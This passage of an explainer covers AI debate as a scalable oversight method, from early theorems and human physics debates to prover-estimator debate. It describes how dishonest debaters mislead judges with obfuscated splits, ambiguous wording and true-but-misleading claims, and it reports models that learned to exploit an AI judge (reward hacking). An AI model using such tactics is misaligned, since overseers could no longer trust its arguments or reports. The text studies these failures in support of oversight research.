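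## What happens when a debater chooses the split?

If a debater split the judgment of that transcript into fourteen questions about the spreadsheet, the opponent could win by mentioning the theft. Debate appeals to people who worry about trusting the splitter because, even if the splitter is trying to mislead the judge, the opponent is just as capable and gains by exposing any fault.

As in Harth's ideal debate, one debater lists subclaims that support a claim, and the opponent picks one to attack. This repeats at each level, so the judge sees only one path through the tree of subclaims. If a capable opponent looked for the worst fault at every level and still ended on a true claim, the branches the judge never saw are probably correct too.

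Irving and colleagues proposed a rule under which refuting just one of the other side's points is enough to win a debate, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Under the proposed rule, a debater who splits a claim and includes a single false subclaim risks losing the whole debate.

In a debate, the judge also doesn't have to work out how to split the task. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations but can compare only two at a time. With amplification, they would need about ten levels of paired comparisons. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares those two.

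The judge doesn't know enough to decide which claim to examine, though. As Barnes explained to Filan, someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know the subject, so they choose. The judge doesn't need to trust the debater who chose the split to be honest, but does depend on the opponent knowing where the fault is.

### The 2018 theorem

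Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked what this judge could decide with the debaters' help.

Without help, the judge can decide only questions that it can quickly work out for itself. If one AI system supplies evidence, the judge can also decide questions whose answers are quick to check, for example by multiplying Cole's two factors to get 2⁶⁷ − 1. If an opponent can reply, the judge can decide whether Alice has a statement to which Bob has no good answer. Each further turn lets the judge decide harder questions. The theorem states that when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length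 of the question, every problem in the class PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debates give the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The prime-counting debate can cover a range too large for any computer to examine number by number. For numbers of up to 2,000 binary digits, 2,000 rounds of halving would be enough to reach a single number, and the judge's part would still be easy.

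Bob's job is much harder than the judge's. In each round he has to say which of Alice's two counts is false, so he needs to know the true counts. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could in theory work these out. If Bob can't, the theorem gives no reason to expect him to win. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They concluded that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict how hard a question the debaters can settle.

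### People debating physics problems

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their work at OpenAI, describes trying debate with people. The debaters knew much more physics than the judges, to imitate AI systems that know more than their overseers. They argued about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which depend more on understanding than on calculation. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount.

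One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, spending at most ten minutes on each debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honest debaters to have a clear advantage.

The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and tended to rush. The researchers later tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these debates weren't reliable either. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test that accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were careful readers who knew little physics.

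The findings are qualitative and show how dishonest debaters could win, but not how often they would. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. People tried to win by any strategy, and the researchers changed the rules when dishonest strategies worked. The researchers dropped their plans for statistical comparisons because playing debates among themselves revealed problems faster.

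In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, so the researchers divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with two to four short claims, objected to each other's claims, and then continued with one of the disputed claims. Under later rules, a debater who wanted to choose that claim had to give up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the fault is can do this several times and regain the lost score by exposing the fault, but a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument keeps losing score because there is no fault to expose.

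Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often split the problem the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's argument, so the new rules had both sides present their own arguments at the same time. The judge could then compare two splits, whereas the drug-trial committee had only one list.

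Other dishonest arguments relied on vague wording. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the split is sound but the second count is wrong. The debater can choose whichever meaning avoids the opponent's attack. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was just after making the claim. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent is attacking. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

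### True claims that mislead together

If a debater's claims are all true but together suggest something false, an opponent who can attack only single claims has no false claim to dispute. In a debate about the drug trial, the honest debater might know that the investigators switched outcomes. But the other side's claims are the committee's four answers, which are all correct, so the honest debater can only deny a true statement and lose.

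Irving and colleagues noticed a related weakness in debates about simulations that involve chance. Alice can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. For example, if she claims that a fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, no single toss would look wrong to the judge.

To counter misleading implications, Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer is better, given that round's subquestions and answers. The honest debater can choose this question, like any other in the round, as the next point of dispute and argue that the other side's claims don't support its answer.

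The extra question doesn't necessarily force the judge to assess the whole trial. The judge can take the four answers as given, and the honest debater can explain why they aren't enough. The debate might then narrow to the claim that the reported outcome was not the registered one, which the judge can settle just by comparing the registry entry with the report. A question like this would also have given the rebuttal writers in Ought's film-review experiment a way to point out missing evidence.

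However, the judge can avoid judging the whole only if the honest debater knows what is missing and can reduce that gap to something small. The dispute about whether the claims support the answer may also have to be split, and that split needs its own extra question. This can continue for several rounds, and it helps only if the judge eventually reaches a question they can answer directly.

Sometimes the disagreement is about how much the evidence proves. Suppose two debaters agree that ten safety studies are accurate and that all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, but disagree about how much that assumption weakens the case. The judge has to know how to combine evidence that shares an assumption, or learn how from the debaters. Irving and colleagues worried about this kind of question, because a debater may have to persuade the judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is valid. In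 such cases, the extra question does leave the judge to assess the whole.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments. They illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The number is the product of two primes, but nobody is known to have found them.

The honest debater says it does. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater applies a test of this kind to RSA-2048 and offers a proof that the test works.

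The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors, chooses a number X, and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who could reliably say which one could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can prevent an easy reply in the first round by limiting both claims to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Only one of the two primes lies in that range, so only one claim is false and the honest debater can't tell which. Without that limit, the honest debater could identify a false claim in the first round, because one prime is below the square root and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, the second claim must be false, and if X is above it, the first claim must be false.

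The split is still sound, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The split would therefore pass both a sufficiency check and the extra question about whether the claims support the answer. So even a perfect sufficiency check doesn't make it safe to accept a split from just anyone, unless someone can also answer the parts. In this debate nobody can, and if the judge accepts claims that the opponent fails to refute, the dishonest debater can win.

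The honest debater could guess which half to attack. If X makes the two halves equally likely to contain the factor, the guess is right half the time. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen half again, and the honest debater guesses again. After 20 rounds, the chance that every guess was right is about one in a million, and it takes about a thousand rounds to reach a single number. When the debate ends, the claim left for the judge will almost certainly be true. In the prime-counting debate, 20 rounds were enough because Bob knew which half was wrong each time.

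The same difficulty can arise in any long argument whose steps must all be correct. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20 of them, chosen at random.

| Faulty steps among the 1,000 | Chance that the checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |

The judge's 20 checks find nothing wrong 98% of the time if one step is faulty, and every time if none is. So a judge who initially thought the two cases equally likely would be only 50.5% confident that no step is faulty after all 20 checks succeed. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments checked this way only if the arguments are small enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make their conclusions wrong.

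The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that an opponent distrusts, because honest arguments can also be long. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The debaters' confidence in any one claim at the bottom differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

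### Why an expert may not be able to help

An expert can have a good reason for rejecting an argument without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed the distances must be equal if no energy was lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that the water from one pipe would go further. She was fairly sure this was wrong, but the perpetual motion argument didn't show which step to attack.

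The judge could have weighed the perpetual-motion argument against the one from Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid this because they expected that comparing two large arguments as wholes would work badly in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Experts often rely on concepts that a layperson doesn't have, or on intuition from many similar problems about which approach will work. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Writing out the steps can produce a much longer argument with a different structure, in which the experts themselves might not notice a mistake. An AI model that has learned useful patterns from its training data could have the same trouble explaining its answers.

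Experts can sometimes tell that an argument looks suspicious. Barnes told Filan that if an argument about mechanics seemed needlessly complicated, she might object that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows little about a subject has the same difficulty, and an expert debater may not be able to justify their suspicion in terms the judge can check.

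Barnes and Christiano think iterated amplification may have the same limitation, because a person can choose a split that includes questions the model can't answer. If the model answers them anyway, the person can't always tell whether the tree is good without examining all of it.

There is limited evidence that obfuscated arguments are a practical problem. Barnes and Christiano could construct them for all the physics questions they studied and saw no way to distinguish them from honest arguments, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes. Barnes told Filan that they had not firmly established the result. RSA-2048 itself probably wouldn't defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain that checking a short proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring the number. Debaters could also write out their whole arguments in advance,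 but only if the arguments are short enough, and in that case a model could simply check every line.

### What recent experiments test

Researchers now use AI models as debaters, but often in simpler debates without recursive splitting. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a format in which one model proposed a solution and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, so the researchers knew the right verdicts. The table shows how much better the judge did with a critic than when it heard only the proposer defend the solution. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

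| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. With gpt-oss, the judge often stopped checking for itself. It verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

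Neither side had to choose a split, and the judge could see the whole problem and solution. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. These results show that a strong model can help a weaker one by pointing out a mistake, such as an input for which a program gives the wrong output. They don't show what happens when the critic knows a solution is wrong but can't find the mistake. Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format, and they leave open whether debate can turn a hard judgment into smaller claims that are easier to judge.

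In some other experiments, the debaters' advantage was information the judge couldn't see. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes human debaters from New York University's debate team arguing about a story the judge couldn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with advice from one side. Elasky and colleagues note that debate tends to help less when judges can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from debaters finding relevant evidence.

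*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes training models on mathematics tasks with rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. Training with debate reduced this problem, which is encouraging evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to exploit. However, the researchers could check the answers in a way that overseers of harder tasks can't.

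Guan and Hou (2026) tested recursive splitting in *When Debate Fails*. One model split a claim about a long passage into subclaims, then split one of those, and continued until it reached a simple claim that a stronger AI model could judge. They used a later protocol meant to defeat obfuscated arguments and compared it with a more conventional debate. They report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead learned to exploit the other model's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour.

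Guan and Hou argue that the models' size doesn't fully explain the failure, because models may not learn in training to follow the incentives in the theory. But both models started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which is so small that it sometimes failed to give a valid probability when the protocol required one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether much stronger models could split claims honestly or find faults in each other's splits.

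## Can a person tell whether someone else's split leaves something out?

When no opponent can point out what a split leaves out, the person looking at it has to notice. If people did this reliably, it would matter much less who chose the split. Psychologists have studied a very similar task using fault trees, diagrams in which engineers sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when some of the branches are missing.

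### A car that won't start

Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". One group of students saw this version, and two other groups saw versions missing three of the six branches. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

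A student who noticed the gap would have put the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Among students who saw the diagram without those three branches, the share for "all other problems" should therefore have risen to about 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%.

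| Group | Branches removed | "All other" with the full diagram | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. For example, students who saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% for those who saw the full diagram. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Similarly, a review that left out some of the ways an AI system could cause harm might make the system look safer.

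The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. About 38 percentage points should have moved into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved 15.5 of them, or 41%. Students who saw the same shortened diagram moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which slightly understates the difference. Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one, so chance may explain some of that difference. But the mechanics still missed more than half of the gap, even though they dealt with the subject every working day.

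Specialists who design real systems also overlook things. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Someone who checked each system separately could have missed this risk.

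### Why people missed the branches

Students who saw the diagram without a battery branch put 22.7% of failures under "all other problems", although students who saw the full diagram blamed the battery alone for 26.4%. Most students must have known that a flat battery can stop a car from starting, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations:

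- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram brings its own branches to mind.
- **Ambiguity.** People may count a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Someone could reasonably put a flat battery under "starting system", for example, in which case they haven't overlooked it.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, so that whatever is left must be rare.

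Russo and Kolzow tested availability by asking people to come up with causes of a fault, and ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories. They also varied how credible the story behind the diagram was. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates like these, and that ambiguity added to the problem whenever the designer couldn't remove it. People had clear expectations of what a credible diagram looks like, but these expectations explained none of the underestimate.

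So the 1978 figures probably exaggerate how much people overlooked, since some of them will have filed the missing causes under other branches. But the credibility result suggests that trust in the diagram wasn't why people underestimated the gap, so warning judges that the splitter may be trying to mislead them might not help much.

If availability is the main cause, a better remedy might be to have judges write their own list of what could matter before they see the splitter's. Writing such a list is part of the splitter's job, and it is difficult for the reasons Harth and Wentworth give. But even a poor list could help, because it might contain an item the splitter left out.

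### Approving an AI agent's plan

An AI agent's plan for a task is also a split, and people increasingly have to approve such plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 participants and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and some neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

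Three of the six plans had faults. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who couldn't change anything.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Both exchanges in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | An unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
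| Set alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was sound. The trip to Japan went wrong even though the agent followed a good plan, because it usually picked the wrong itinerary.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". On the currency task, the share of correct results rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged sound plans. When the agent worked without supervision, it set the alarms correctly 95% of the time from its own plan and 75% of the time from plans that participants could edit. Across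 the six tasks, editing made no significant difference to accuracy, but it took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans.

This is good evidence that people trust plausible-looking plans, but weaker evidence that they can't spot an omission. The currency plan listed both exchanges, so its text wasn't missing a step. It failed because the system could carry out only one action for each main step, a rule participants had learned in a tutorial and had to apply to notice the fault. The credit card plan did leave out a step. According to He and colleagues, the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it, yet they scored 78% of the runs as correct, so people who trusted that plan were usually right.

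Participants noticed the fault more easily once the agent had finished. Among those who couldn't change anything, 11% distrusted the currency plan beforehand, but 48% distrusted the outcome. Seeing that the agent had made only one exchange probably made the problem more obvious. About half still trusted the outcome, although the agent had done only half of the job.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) studied people who knew much more about their tasks. Sixteen researchers worked on open questions from their own projects with an AI agent that proposed plans they could change before or during the work. Of the 86 steps that the agent and the researchers completed, the researchers had edited 28. They also added 12 steps and deleted four. They accepted most of what the agent proposed, but they did not simply approve its plans.

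The researchers made some of those additions after they had seen results. One read the agent's summaries of several papers and then added a step asking for possible next steps. Feng and colleagues think this movement between planning and doing made their system useful. That fits the currency result, since in both studies people learned something from the work that they hadn't seen in the plan.

The study can't show how many omissions the researchers missed, because nobody planted any. In a later week-long trial with seven of the researchers, one said that the agent's steps for finding papers gave them "more faith that I was getting a good coverage of the field". The steps may well have improved coverage, but the study didn't measure it, and such confidence can be misplaced. The shortened car diagrams made people feel that a list covered more than it did.

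### Writing down why the parts are enough

Engineers who write safety cases can make the sufficiency check explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification for every step from subclaims to a claim, in addition to the side claim that nothing else could spoil the step. The author must also record and address reasons why a step might fail, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters.

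If the hospital committee had to follow this practice, it would have to claim something like "a trial that passes these four checks can't be misleading in any other way". Few people would sign that without looking for support, and they would probably find outcome switching when they looked.

A written justification for the split helps because it gives people a statement they can dispute, rather than a vague question about whether anything seems to be missing. It also shows who is responsible for that statement. But a careless splitter can write an empty justification, such as "these are the standard checks", and a dishonest one can write a persuasive justification for a bad split. The reviewer then has to judge the justification as well as the split.

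It isn't known whether reviewers who read such justifications catch more omissions. The case for them rests on argument and engineers' experience, and controlled comparisons seem to be lacking. The car experiment suggests that a reminder alone won't be enough, since people in it were told that the list was probably incomplete and had a labelled space for everything else. In Ought's film-review experiment, judges who had to decide whether subclaims established a claim still overlooked missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence for a side claim to come from outside the list, which is a reason to expect their practice to do better than a reminder, but someone would have to test it.

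A test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could take several good safety cases, remove an important subclaim from half of them, and give the same cases to reviewers with and without written justifications. The complete cases are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every omission, and because reviewers sometimes make good plans worse.

### Judging one split at a time

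A judge in one of the oversight schemes would have to accept or reject a split, whereas the students in these studies estimated percentages. Even a vague sense that something is missing might be enough to reject it. Suppose a judge accepts a list of causes only if they think it leaves out less than 20% of the problem. Going by the averages, a student would have accepted the car diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a mechanic would have narrowly rejected it. A stricter limit would catch more gaps, but people put 6% to 8% under "all other problems" even with the full diagram, so a very strict limit would also reject good lists.

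A judge might also have more time and training than the participants, most of whom were students or people doing short online studies. But the participants were judging familiar things. Nearly everyone in the car study knew something about cars, and the mechanics knew a great deal. A person supervising work beyond human scale may know less about the subject than the students knew about cars, and so would probably be worse at noticing what is missing.

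The judge also usually sees a split before anyone has answered its parts, and sometimes never sees the result. In the currency task, that was when people were worst at noticing the fault. Letting the judge return to a split after seeing some answers might work better, but it would take more of the judge's time.

Accepting a split only when judges are nearly certain it is complete may not be a reliable check. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, they did only somewhat better. Choosing between causes of death is different from checking a list, but near-certainty may be no more reliable when judges check a list.

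The most encouraging figure for oversight is that students who saw the full car diagram blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39% of failures. Students who didn't see those branches added only about 6 points to "all other problems". People could therefore see that a cause mattered once someone had named it, but otherwise gave it little weight. A judge shown the committee's four questions might well accept them, yet see the problem at once if someone asked whether the investigators had switched outcomes. These findings suggest giving little weight to a judge's feeling that a split is complete, and more to whether somebody who knows the subject has tried to name what is missing.

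## Can rules make it safe to let an untrusted party choose the split?

People are poor at noticing what a split leaves out, so some researchers have looked for debate rules under which a debater who makes a bad split loses, even if the judge notices nothing wrong. A bad split can be unsound, or, like the one in the RSA-2048 debate, it can be sound but contain a false subclaim that neither debater can find. The newest rules deal well with the second problem, but they rely on people to judge whether a split is sound.

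### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by not splitting anything during the debate. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. Alice therefore can't rely on a claim that nobody can evaluate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on this work, gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review involves many small judgments, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice predicts how a person would make each one, and a person makes only the one that Bob disputes.

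The drawback is that an argument written in steps a person can judge might be impossibly long, because an AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that it learned from a huge amount of text. Suppose Alice's own argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps, so writing out everything takes a million. If Alice writes down her own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one that Bob disputes, she needs 2,000. But this works only if Bob knows which step to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument he doesn't.

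One idea is to let Bob give Alice a similar problem whose answer he already knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask Alice which half of the range contains the smaller one. If she can't say, she probably had no grounds for her claims about RSA-2048 either. According to the same post, this works in some cases and fails in others.

### Asking the objector for probabilities

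Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely it is to be in each place. In the current version, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subquestions and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
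3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subquestions, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. A fixed rule turns Bob's new probabilities into a probability for the original question, to compare with his earlier one. If he was off in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap and he loses the same amount. If he was off in the other direction, she pays him.
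5. Alice picks one subquestion, and the debate continues with that question and Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, a person answers the last question, and the final payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from that answer.

The stakes rise in every round, so catching Bob late outweighs anything Alice lost to him earlier.

In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice falsely claims that there is no prime factor up to the square root. Bob runs the quick test and gives her claim a probability of zero. She divides the range into two halves that are equally likely to contain the factor. Bob gives each half a 50% chance and says that exactly one contains it, which is consistent with giving her claim a probability of zero. Alice picks a half and divides it again, and Bob gives each quarter a 25% chance. After 20 rounds, he gives the remaining range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the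 factor. When they reach a single number, the judge will almost certainly find that it isn't a factor, but Bob's probability already reflects this, so Alice could make money only by knowing where the factor is.

Under the earlier rules, Bob had to guess correctly 20 times in a row to get that far, but now he only has to admit that he doesn't know.

### What makes a split stable

This rule also helps a dishonest Bob. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob says the conclusion is false because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. His numbers are consistent. Alice knows every step is right, but whichever one she picks, she can show only that Bob was off by a tenth of a percentage point. From the outside, this debate looks the same as one where Alice is hiding a mistake.

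The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each answer to a subquestion has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold even if the mistakes tend to occur together. The number ρ measures how sensitive the combined answer is to errors in the parts. It is 1,000 for the proof, since 1,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of error each could together make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

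Overlapping evidence does better. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers correctly support some claim, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. In the worst case, where the mistakes always come in groups of exactly 17, that chance can reach 39%, so ρ is 39% / 10%, or about 4.

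The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, was wrong because it defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and are among the six authors listed on the July 2026 version. Anyone who used the original theorem in the meantime would have relied on a mistake that took specialists up to a year to correct.

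### What the theorem guarantees

Under the corrected theorem, Alice is sure of a positive average payoff, however capable Bob is, if she can find a stable split at every level and answer all the subquestions. If she gives wrong answers, some Bob can keep her average payoff low using not much more computing power than she does. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain by choosing an unstable split, but an honest Alice who has only an unstable split will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

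The guarantee has some limits that matter in practice:

- **It holds on average.** The payoffs reward Alice for answering correctly across many questions, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
- **It shows only that a good enough Bob exists.** The proof constructs him using the true answers at every stage, so nobody could actually build him that way. Training might or might not produce him.
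- **Bob's work grows quickly with the size of the split.** The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subquestions. For ten subquestions, that factor is about a billion.

Developers would also have to train Bob more often than Alice, so that he can adapt whenever she changes her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the biggest empirical question is how to design a training setup that does what the theory predicts.

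### Should the result change minds?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the paper's first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight that relies on splitting tasks. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading", though the July 2026 version kept it.

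Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Buhl's debate safety case, asked why. He thought that even if Barnes had already realised that obfuscated arguments only stop honest debaters from winning, the result should be significant news to most people who had worried about them. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way. She said that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that it is hard to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. She didn't think the protocol did so for the examples in her original post.

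They disagree less about the theorem than about whether it matters more to avoid false conclusions or to accept true ones. Avoiding false conclusions is useful only if the protocol still accepts enough true ones. The protocol is better than rejecting everything because it accepts stable arguments, but how much better depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought the protocol ruled out any argument in which every step must be correct. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

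The question matters for the safety case Buhl outlined, which relied on this protocol before its publication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems will turn out to be of two types. A computer could exactly check arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. But someone also has to find that evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

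Pfau suggested a test case in which stable arguments may be hard to find. The debaters can see a textbook proof that the judge can't, and they argue about whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

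### Letting Bob object to a fragile split

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, presented simpler rules for the same kind of problem. Bob gives no probabilities and, unlike in ordinary debate, doesn't need to know which subclaim is wrong. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers, combined by a rule agreed in advance, must give the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
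2. Bob works out how sensitive the split is. If it is above an agreed limit, he shows this and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that favour the ones the conclusion depends on most.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges it, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

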